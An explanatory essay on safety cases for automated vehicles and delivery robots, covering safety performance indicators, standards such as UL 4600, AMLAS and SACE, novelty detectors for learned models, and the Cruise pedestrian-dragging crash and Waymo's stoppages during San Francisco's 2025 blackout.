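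A metric counts as a safety performance indicator (SPI) only if it has a threshold. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the voting draft of UL 4600 required developers to support a claim about perception with at least two figures, the rate of missed objects and the rate of false detections. A camera's failure to detect 1 per cent of objects could be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the other sensors detect, so the safety case has to state how many misses the vehicle can tolerate.

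An SPI also differs from a runtime monitor, which acts on a single machine within a fraction of a second. Many SPIs make sense only across a fleet. In an example from Koopman and Kane, a safety case claims that there will be at most one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A single incident does not falsify the claim, because it may be the one allowed. The developers have to check the fleet's history to see whether there have been too many.

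Lagging indicators count events such as collisions and near misses, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. Ratiu and colleagues point out that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600, because a developer who waits for collisions learns about a problem too late.

For the delivery robot, the number of collisions would be a lagging indicator, and the number of kerb readings that do not match the map would be a leading one. The standard highly recommends comparing the two. If the mismatches halved over a year but the robots entered the road unexpectedly as often as before, the developers would have to conclude that mismatches were a poor predictor of unexpected road entries.

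### A breach in service

Suppose the delivery robot has passed its hose test, and the safety case now relies on the assumption that one dry-weather crossing in 20,000 has a flooded kerb. The developers decide to treat this assumption as a claim and monitor it. The fleet makes about 30,000 crossings in 30 days, so the developers expect 1.5 flooded kerbs.

The threshold has to allow for chance. If floods occur independently at the expected rate, three or more will turn up in 19 per cent of 30-day periods, which would cause more than two false alarms a year. Five or more will turn up in only about 2 per cent. The developers therefore set the threshold at five, and the record of a breach could look like this:

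| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In dry weather, at most one crossing in 20,000 has a flooded kerb. |
| Metric | Flooded kerbs per 30,000 dry-weather crossings. Staff check the camera images whenever a kerb reading does not match the map. |
| Threshold | Five. |
| Breach | Seven flooded kerbs in April 2027. |
| Cause | The water company is flushing its pipes through hydrants on two delivery routes. |
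| Immediate response | Dispatchers stop all side-road crossings on both routes. |
| Revised claim | In dry weather, at most one crossing in 20,000 has a flooded kerb, excluding streets where the water company has planned work. |
| New mitigation | Dispatchers check the water company's schedule every morning and avoid those streets. |
| New open doubt | Fire crews also open hydrants, without notice. Nobody has estimated how often. |

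Seven flooded kerbs in 30,000 crossings is about one in 4,300. If that rate continued all year, the upper estimate for late detections at flooded kerbs would rise from 0.06 to 0.28 a year, or about one every three and a half years. The fleet would probably still meet its overall criterion, which allows about seven unplanned road entries a year. But the developers have to investigate, because until they find the cause, they don't know whether the rate will rise further.

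A more serious case could call for a stronger immediate response. Ratiu and colleagues describe a range from wider safety margins, such as a lower speed, through restrictions on where the vehicles operate, to grounding the fleet. Developers may also have to change the software or the training data.

A 30-day period without a breach is weak evidence that floods are as rare as the developers claim, because the count would still stay below five in about 82 per cent of such periods if floods were twice as common. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge a similar problem at launch, when all SPIs should be within their thresholds but there is too little service data for much confidence.

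The metric can also miss events it should count. Staff look at an image only when a kerb reading does not match the map, so a flood that happens to produce a matching reading is not counted. A large safety case also has too many claims for developers to give each one an SPI.

To find such gaps, Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the other SPIs. One would record any accident that happened without an earlier breach lower in the safety case. If a delivery robot rolled off a flooded kerb in a month with no mismatches, the developers would learn that they were measuring the wrong thing. Ratiu and colleagues present their set of meta-SPIs as only a starting point.

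### Who reads the safety case

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can work for the same company as the developers. Under the first edition, the assessor mainly checked that the safety case was complete and traceable. Since the second edition, of March 2022, the assessor has also had to examine its technical substance, according to Koopman, who wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022). This change is important because a complete safety case can still contain a bad argument. However, the requirement cannot guarantee that the assessor reads the case carefully. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off reports without reading them.

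The public may never learn the result. After the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". The assessment report states how far the developers have met the standard's requirements but does not include the contents of the safety case, which UL 4600 does not require them to show to anyone outside the company.

### What the companies have published

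The robotaxi company Waymo described the tests, analyses and internal approvals behind its driverless service in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company turns such evidence into a safety case.

Waymo sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as getting too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from the surrounding service, such as badly secured cargo. When Waymo sets acceptance criteria for driving behaviour, it considers how severe the harm could be and whether its vehicle started the conflict or responded to someone else's mistake. It also separates normal driving from driving with a degraded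 system.

Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". They say that Waymo assesses degraded driving separately, but they do not present the safety case itself, which readers would need to find out which faults a car can keep driving with and where it stops after the others.

Favarò and colleagues also respond to Nancy Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. They hope that publishing the method will counter the belief that companies write safety cases after the fact to highlight favourable results. Publication makes it harder to change the method quietly after a disappointing test, but outsiders can detect such a change only if they also see the results.

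Waymo's top claim, the "absence of unreasonable risk", is open to dispute. Favarò and colleagues defend the wording because no activity is free of risk and because American law uses the same idea for vehicles on public roads. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, replies that the phrase means only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to be recalled. He compares it to describing food as non-toxic when people want to know whether it is edible.

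The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, by Wagner and Carlan, is a template for any developer of self-driving vehicles. They published the first nine levels of its argument because they believe safety should not be a competitive advantage. The top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its ODD. Three claims support it: the organisation is trustworthy, its engineers designed and tested the system rigorously, and the company deals properly with hazards it discovers in service. Developers can attach SPIs from a catalogue of templates. Because the framework does not describe a particular fleet, each company has to add its own unhandled conditions and fallbacks, and can keep them private.

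Truck operators also use UL 4600, which has covered autonomous trucks since its third edition (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Gatik, which delivers goods for Walmart and Kroger, calls the standard the "ideal foundation" for its safety case framework. In a statement that UL Standards & Engagement quotes, Gatik praises it for "dictating a level of safety" without insisting on a particular technology. UL 4600 doesn't require a particular technology, but it leaves the level of safety to the developer. A customer who read Gatik's statement could easily think that an outside body had set that level.

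None of these publications lists the conditions a working fleet cannot handle, with the fallback for each. Waymo's papers and the Open Autonomy framework describe the method, while Gatik's statement names only the standard its method is based on.

### Whether to publish the record

The basic argument for disclosure is that outsiders cannot check a record they have not seen. A wheelchair user cannot find out whether the delivery robot's developers considered blocked ramps, and a fire chief cannot find out how to move a robot that has stopped in the road. Wagner and Carlan, who have worked with the industry for years, add that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk". The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case were able to find a counter-example to one of its claims because they could read the claim.

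Developers can object that the record contains trade secrets. The 2,000 test approaches and the hose test cost money, and a competitor could use the results to avoid repeating them. That is a good reason to withhold test data and the details of the kerb detector, but not to hide that the robots do not cross side roads after heavy rain, since a competitor could learn that by watching them for a day.

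Security is a more difficult objection to publishing the record. Someone who knows that the robot stops when it cannot find a kerb could lay a tarpaulin over one and steal the groceries. UL 4600 covers foreseeable abuse, so the safety case has to address this attack whether or not the record is public. But if the developers know of a pattern that makes the detector report a kerb in the wrong place, publishing it could help a vandal send robots into traffic. They should keep that entry confidential at least until they have fixed the detector.

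Developers may also fear that a court will use their candour against them. The record for the flooded kerb contains the sentence "The operations director accepts the risk until 31 January 2027." If a robot rolled off a flooded kerb on 20 January and injured a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer would read that sentence aloud in court. Keeping the record secret offers limited protection, because a court can often order a company to hand over internal documents. An engineer worried about a lawsuit may therefore write "continue to monitor wet-weather performance" instead of "standing water can hide the kerb", and the next engineer will not know what to test.

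A candid record can help the company too. This one shows that the developers found the problem, restricted the robots, and gave a named engineer a deadline. A company with no record might have to explain why it never considered puddles. Which effect is stronger would depend on local law and whether the developers did what the record required.

Much of the dispute is about details that the public does not need. The delivery robot's developers could publish a page like this and keep the test data for the assessor:

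| Condition | What the robot does | What people nearby can do |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, and 12 hours afterwards | It does not cross side roads. | Nothing. |
| The robot cannot find both kerbs | It waits on the pavement beside the ramp. | Call the number on the lid if it is in the way. |
| Power fails in the road | It stops with its brake on. Staff should arrive within five minutes. | Warn drivers if it is safe to do so, and call the number on the lid. |
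| A fire engine or ambulance approaches | It cannot recognise the vehicle and may keep moving or stop in its path. | Emergency crews can call a priority number to have an operator stop or move it. |

Competitors would learn little from this page, and thieves only slightly more. The last row is embarrassing, but it is the one the fire service needs most. Outsiders would still not know whether the page was complete, so the independent assessor could compare it with the safety case and publish a signed statement of any omissions, including how many entries the developers had withheld for security reasons.

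## Learned components in the safety argument

An assessor can check the delivery robot's braking software by reading its rules. The kerb detector is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers rather than on rules like these. The developers set those numbers by training the network on photographs in which people had marked the edge of the kerb. The assessor cannot work out from these numbers what the detector will do when leaves cover half a kerb.

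### What a trained model leaves unwritten

Developers of hand-written software usually start by specifying what it should do. For a trained model, much of that specification exists only in the training data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that this appeals to developers but causes serious problems for rare events. If no training photograph shows a flooded kerb, the data contain no requirement to detect one, and this omission can happen without anyone deciding to make it.

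Written requirements also have gaps, because people's intentions are broader than anything a developer can test. Burton and McDermid call this difference the semantic gap. In an AMLAS example, "identify pedestrians" becomes a requirement that every box the detector draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that would hold them. A detector that drew no boxes would meet this requirement, so the guidance also requires it to detect pedestrians with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but that figure doesn't show which pedestrians it misses.

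A network's failures can also be hard to describe. An engineer who knows that a depth sensor cannot measure through water can predict trouble at any flooded kerb. But AMLAS gives an example of a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from the weather and works safely at every tested value except three isolated points. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) explains that a slight change in a network's input can change its output significantly. The robot's developers may write "fails in low sun" when the failure actually depends on one type of stone seen from one angle.

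A good average makes such failures easy to miss. The delivery robot's test report has two late detections in 2,000 approaches. Suppose both happened in the dappled shade of trees:

| Approaches | Number | Late detections | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb in dappled shade | 20 | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| All other kerbs | 1,980 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

Claim 1.1 allows one late detection in 300 approaches, and the total appears to be well within that limit. But on a leafy route where 30 per cent of the kerbs are in dappled shade, the same detector would be late about once in 33 approaches. Both late detections occurred among the 20 shaded approaches. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it would happen only about once in 10,000 times if late detections were unrelated to shade. The rate of late detection in shade is much less certain, and with so few shaded approaches it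 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 per cent.

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure. DeepMind reported excellent accuracy, but 93.6 per cent of the patients in the training data were male. Anyone could have checked for that imbalance because the records included each patient's sex. The robot's developers, by contrast, can count shaded kerbs only if somebody thinks to label the shade.

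In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use traffic signs to show where gaps like these come from. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. More photographs could help with the rare sign, but the developers might have to accept a lower overall score to get the model to learn the sign it missed.

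### What AMLAS adds to the record

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. It has six stages, from defining what the component must do to installing it in the machine. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence that developers have to produce.

Developers have to write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, which would help expose the robot's hidden gaps. For the kerb detector, they could require photographs taken from the robot's camera height and at least 1,000 kerbs in dappled shade. The labels that people add must also be accurate. In an eye-scan study cited by Hawkins and colleagues, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels instead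 of taking a majority vote.

Developers also withhold a set of test data from the people who train the model, and record the assumptions behind its use, such as good light. The robot then needs a way to check those assumptions while it operates.

The most useful document for planning a fallback is the "erroneous behaviour log". Developers use it to predict the wrong outputs the model will produce and the bad inputs it will receive, so that the rest of the system can tolerate them. For example, a pedestrian who walks behind a lamp post may vanish from a few camera frames. The car can ignore the gap and assume the pedestrian is still there.

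Another AMLAS example concerns a pedestrian detector that should be 80 per cent accurate but cannot achieve this in every frame. The car uses the majority result over several frames. If each frame is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five frames is right about 94 per cent of the time. But a flooded kerb would appear in all five frames, so the detector could make the same mistake in each. The log should therefore separate brief errors, which voting can correct, from persistent ones, which need another sensor or a fallback.

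*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing mainly on development. The criticism is partly fair. AMLAS requires developers to show that the system monitors the model in service, but it refers them to other documents for the evidence that the model stays safe there. It also assumes that somebody has correctly worked out what the whole machine needs from the model.

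### Outside the defined context

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the companion guidance for the whole machine. It divides the safety case into operation inside and outside the defined context, the part of the world for which the developers have assured the machine. York first issued it in 2022, and the current version dates from July 2026.

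For operation outside the context, developers have to support three claims. The machine knows when it is leaving, it has a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside, and it stays safe while crossing the boundary. The evidence includes:

- a description of the conditions outside and the hazardous scenarios they could cause
- the method the machine uses to recognise the boundary, with its approximations
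- an analysis of how that recognition could fail
- a model of the transitions between autonomous and non-autonomous operation
- a minimum risk strategy, with a justification and test results.

Recognising the boundary is often the hardest part, because a machine may have no sensor for the relevant condition. In one SACE example, a car must not drive itself in very heavy rain but cannot measure rain intensity directly, so it relies on the sensor that switches its wipers to rapid. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. A drone could similarly treat 12 km/h as its wind limit when the real limit is 15 km/h, which leaves a margin for slow or noisy readings.

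The delivery robot's rule against crossing during heavy rain, or for 12 hours afterwards, is also a substitute. Under SACE, developers examine whether recognition of the boundary could come too early or too late, be missed or false, or last too long or too short a time. The rule would miss flooding from a burst pipe in dry weather. If a blocked drain kept a corner under water for two days, the rule would expire too soon. Most corners drain within an hour, so there the rule would last too long and cancel deliveries unnecessarily.

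SACE also calls for evidence when the fallback is a human operator. It cites experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking control. That figure may not apply to someone steering a slow robot remotely, but it is more than seven times as long as the robot takes to cross.

Hawkins and colleagues concede that developers can analyse conditions outside the operating context only if they can imagine them. Inside that context, a boundary check can also miss inputs that are unfamiliar to a learned component. For example, a worn kerb on a mapped route on a dry, bright day is within the robot's ODD, so the check would not flag it, even if the kerb detector's training data included no kerb like it.

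### Road vehicles and the BIG argument

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. As Nolte and colleagues quote it, it covers models that make predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". It therefore doesn't cover hand-written rules, but it would cover the kerb detector if the robot were a road vehicle.

According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), developers have to maintain a structured argument throughout the system's life. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which they should derive requirements for the AI. These include a definition of the inputs it can receive, an analysis of how it could fail, and any weaknesses that appear in service. If a vehicle meets an unforeseen condition that exposes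 a weakness, the developers should write a requirement for the next version to address it.

The specification starts from targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes somebody has already derived those targets from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. The delivery robot shows how much work that can involve. Its developers accept about seven unplanned entries into the road per year across the fleet. Claim 1.1 allows one late detection in 300 approaches, which could mean about 1,200 a year. If each one would otherwise send a robot into the road, the monitor that compares kerb readings with the map has to stop the robot in all but about one case in 170, and the remaining failures would still use up the entire allowance. The detection target in Claim 1.1 is therefore good enough only if the developers can also prove that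 the monitor is this reliable.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles, including the danger that a slow answer delays the steering. It finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour fits what people want.

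*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical arguments inside a wider one that is "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" (BIG). The wider argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, connects those concerns to claims about the machine and its models, and builds on established safety practice. For the delivery robot, the developers would have to write down who benefits and who bears the risk. For example, the robot might block a ramp that a wheelchair user needs while it delivers someone else's groceries, a conflict that the kerb detector's accuracy does not measure.

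### Detecting unfamiliar input

To protect against gaps inside the ODD, developers can have the machine estimate when its model's output is unreliable. The simplest signal is the model's confidence score. If the kerb detector gives its best reading a score of 0.4 and the developers have set the minimum at 0.7, the robot treats the kerb as missing and stops. This fails when the detector gives a wrong reading a high score. It also fails when an object detector misses a person, because the detector scores only the objects it reports.

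An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an image resembles the training data. One common method converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, then measures the distance from a new image to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the machine starts its fallback.

This measures unfamiliarity, which is different from error. A robot may read the kerb correctly beside an unfamiliar bright pink van, yet misread a familiar kerb in dappled shade. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how much the difference matters for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. Each monitor accepted or rejected photographs, and the researchers counted how many of the people in the accepted photographs the detector had found. They set each monitor to reject about 5 per cent of the ordinary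 photographs in which the detector had found everyone.

Without a gate, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in ordinary photographs. The results with a gate were:

| Gate | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow or fog | Average over six kinds of unusual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to training images (KNN) | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Unusual patterns in features (ViM) | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
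| Unusual links between features (GRAM) | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| New method (KGFP) | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

The three standard gates barely helped on ordinary photographs. The new method did much better because the researchers trained it on examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two do not match. Meaningless input should also set off the alarm, which is a sensible default, because two unrelated sets of features will almost certainly not match.

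Even so, the detector missed 15.5 per cent of the people in the ordinary photographs that the new gate accepted. On the unusual images, the new gate was only 1.4 percentage points better than the best standard one. These figures do not show how often a car would miss a pedestrian, because the photographs include people who are tiny or partly hidden, and the detector ran only once on each one. Five of the six kinds of unusual image are artworks or crafts, such as cartoons and tattoos, so the column for rain, snow or fog is more relevant to a street.

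A single figure can also hide two different mistakes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar objects, counts the objects a system overlooks separately from those it mistakes for something familiar. A robot that overlooks an unfamiliar mobility scooter may drive into it. If the robot mistakes the scooter for a parked bicycle, it may stop in time but wrongly predict that the scooter will stay still.

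Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose a novelty detector catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar crossings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. If the fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day, of which about four are unfamiliar, the detector would raise about 54 alarms, and only one in 15 would be real. A remote operator who has dismissed 14 false alarms may not look carefully at the next one.

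Developers can also check the output against a written rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that tests a running AI component against formal specifications, moves the machine to a safe state after a violation, and logs the event for later improvements. The delivery robot's map check is similar and does not require judging whether an image looks familiar.

### A record for the novelty detector

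A failure that the novelty detector does not notice is a known unknown about the detector itself. It needs its own entry, because adding the detector may otherwise look like a reason to close every doubt about the kerb model. For the delivery robot, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The novelty detector may accept an image that the kerb detector misreads. |
| Status | Open. |
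| Evidence | The test team collected 200 images that the kerb detector misreads. The novelty detector accepted 60. |
| Known weak spots | Dappled shade (accepted 14 of 20) and water that reflects the pavement (accepted 9 of 15). |
| Not tested | Fresh paint, fallen banners, a scratched lens. |
| False alarms | 5 per cent of ordinary crossings. |
| Shared weakness | Both detectors use the same camera image. |
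| Other protection | The map check stops the robot if the kerb reading is in the wrong place. |
| Residual risk | A misread kerb gets past both checks. Nobody has measured how often. |
| Owner | The lead perception engineer, who must test both checks together by 28 February 2027. |
| Events that reopen the record after closure | Retraining either detector, changing the threshold, fitting a new camera. |

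The novelty detector misses 30 per cent of these misreadings. Suppose the map check misses 10 per cent. If the two checks fail independently, 3 per cent get past both. But if the novelty detector accepts every image that the map check misses, 10 per cent get past both, and the novelty detector adds nothing. The developers cannot tell from separate tests which figure is closer to the truth, so the owner has to run both checks on the same images.

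### Is learning the real source of the difficulty?

Nolte and colleagues think that researchers and standards separate "AI-related" problems too sharply from other problems. In their view, much of the difficulty comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation however they build the machine. Their example is a pedestrian about to step out from between parked cars. If nobody has specified that parked cars can hide people, a hand-written program could drive past too fast just as easily as a learned one.

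Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, argue that developers of autonomous systems need more confidence that they have understood the hazardous scenarios before the machine starts work, because no human will be there to deal with surprises. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* reports that its statistical methods are largely independent of the technology, although learned models need extra care because they can fit their training data too closely.

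One way to test this view is to imagine replacing the robot's neural network with a hand-written program that looks for a long, straight edge. Water would still hide the kerb, the developers would still not have thought of everything, and an average over 2,000 approaches could still conceal a group of approaches on which the program does poorly. Nolte and colleagues are right about all three problems.

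*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) covers the opposite case, a learned model that does not have to interpret a street. The model estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. Because the system has no complex sensors, the study does not need ISO 21448, the standard for hazards such as the flooded kerb, but it still needs ISO/PAS 8800. Learning therefore brings some problems of its own, and Nolte and colleagues acknowledge several, including opaque models, sensitivity to small changes in the input and dataset quality.

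Most of the difficulties with the kerb detector have both causes:

| Difficulty | With hand-written software | What learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirements | Nobody can list every condition on a street. | Some requirements exist only as examples, so a reviewer cannot easily see what is missing. |
| Failures that are hard to describe | An engineer can often trace a failure to a rule. | There may be no readable rule to find. |
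| Averages that hide weak subgroups | The same problem. | Training for the best average can sacrifice a rare group. |
| Unfamiliar input | The program may give a wrong answer without warning. | What counts as unfamiliar depends on the training data as well as the ODD. |
| Repairs | An engineer can change one rule and review its effects. | Retraining can change the model's answers in unrelated conditions. |

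Most of the conditions that developers have to record come from the open world. Learning mainly weakens the evidence about them, because a good result on one kerb is weaker evidence about the next than it would be for ordinary software, and a repair can invalidate an earlier result. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge in AMLAS that working out how to correct a model after a failed test is harder than correcting ordinary software.

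Developers should record whether each doubt comes from the world, the sensors or the model. The doubt about flooded kerbs comes from the world and the depth sensor, but the doubt about dappled shade may come from the model. If developers close the doubt about shade after adding 1,000 photographs, they should still repeat the shade test whenever they retrain the detector, even if only to recognise snow.

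## Robotaxi stoppages and known gaps, 2023 to 2026

Robotaxis carry passengers through city traffic without a driver, so their fallbacks have to work among pedestrians, buses and fire engines. Between 2023 and 2026, four failures exposed wrong assumptions about what happens when a robotaxi stops or fails to recognise that it should.

### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 m as it pulled towards the side of the road.

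Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline. The main events were:

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 m from the point of impact. |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends its first braking command. |
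| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h. Its software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 s | It stops. |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over. |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants in Arizona connect. The car is already moving. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest. |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car moved off because its software had located the impact incorrectly. The software used the pedestrian's tracked position from just before the collision. The laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

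A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled edge on its map made it treat the spot as unsuitable. The software needed the pedestrian's location. Recognising the object as a pedestrian would not have helped, because after a collision the software already treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

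A safety case for this fallback would have to claim that leaving the traffic lane after a minor collision reduces the risk. That claim depends on the car locating the person correctly, but the car relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of her. Other evidence was available from a side camera, which showed her legs throughout, and from the anti-lock brakes, which activated as a wheel ran over her.

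The car stopped dragging her because her body held it back and disrupted its wheel speeds, which triggered a monitor that could not identify the cause. Koopman notes that without the monitor, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing tracking a pedestrian through such an accident. The exact sequence was unusual, but parts of it were foreseeable, since other drivers cause crashes, maps contain errors, and sensors mounted on a car are poor at detecting what is underneath it. Koopman also suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

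Koopman and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman points out that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. A few seconds earlier, while she was crossing that lane, the robotaxi had also more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman and Exponent agree that an attentive driver would have stayed put and investigated after the first impact instead of moving again.

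Cruise's response to the accident made matters worse. Its remote assistants saw and heard the collision within seconds, but the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning. When Cruise then met regulators, it relied on a video instead of pointing out the dragging, and poor internet connections disrupted the video in several meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The chief executive later resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

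Cruise also recalled 950 units of its driving software. According to NHTSA (2023), the federal road-safety regulator, the software's collision-detection part could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* quotes the company's estimate that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

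Cruise had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent, so the accident was unlikely but not very surprising. A fleet with the same weakness would have between 3 and 27 such collisions, on average, over 270 million miles.

The pavement delivery robot could make a similar mistake. Under its fallback record, it continues to the far pavement if the depth sensor fails mid-crossing. If a cyclist hit the robot and broke that sensor, the robot would set off even though the cyclist might be lying against its wheels, where the front range sensor cannot detect them. The developers should add a bump sensor and a rule that the robot stays still after a knock until a remote operator has looked around it.

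Koopman similarly recommends that robotaxis wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Collisions are rare, so a small remote team could handle those requests. Waymo's cars also asked for human confirmation at some dark traffic lights, and lights can go dark all over a city at once.

### San Francisco's blackout: too many cars asking for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

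Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 per cent of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and one car could stop several times. SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

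*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city's emergency services. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third Waymo to make room for more fire engines. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

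Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, and that requests began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 p.m. It suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Reports to the city peaked after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m., because cars without passengers were still on the streets.

Waymo's procedure depended on remote assistants answering promptly, but waits can grow suddenly when demand rises. Suppose 20 assistants each take one minute to answer a request. At 15 requests a minute, cars barely wait. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will get its answer in 15 minutes. In practice, waiting cars would send fewer new requests, but they would also block the cars behind them.

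Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) compares that with about 3,000 robotaxis, or one assistant for every 43 cars. That could be plenty on an ordinary day, but the ratio is a poor guide to a blackout, when hundreds of cars in one city may need help in the same few minutes.

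At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also blamed the surge in remote-assistance requests for slow answers on the hotline. The same event therefore stopped the cars and delayed the people who were supposed to move them.

A blackout can simultaneously increase the number of stops, how long each lasts and how dangerous each minute stopped is. Suppose it causes 20 times as many stops and each lasts five times as long. San Francisco's fire department received 58 per cent more calls than usual on the day of its blackout, so each minute might be about 1.5 times as dangerous. Together, these increases would multiply the risk by 150. Varying only one factor at a time in the analysis would miss most of that increase.

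#### What people knew beforehand

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution during its early deployment, and that the procedure worked in smaller outages. The fleet then became too large for it. Developers can prevent this by listing fleet growth in the safety case among the events that reopen a record. For example, they could retest the procedure whenever the number of cars doubles.

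There had been more specific warnings. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers made five hotline calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response. In 2024, Koopman and the law professor William Widen described a group of robotaxis that stopped after a concert overloaded the mobile network. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, they asked what would happen if a disaster cut power to traffic signals. The gap was therefore a known unknown to people outside Waymo, whether or not the company had recorded it.

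Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency planning. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, the order in which remote assistants answer requests could matter as much as their speed, because the first car in the request queue may be stuck behind the tenth.

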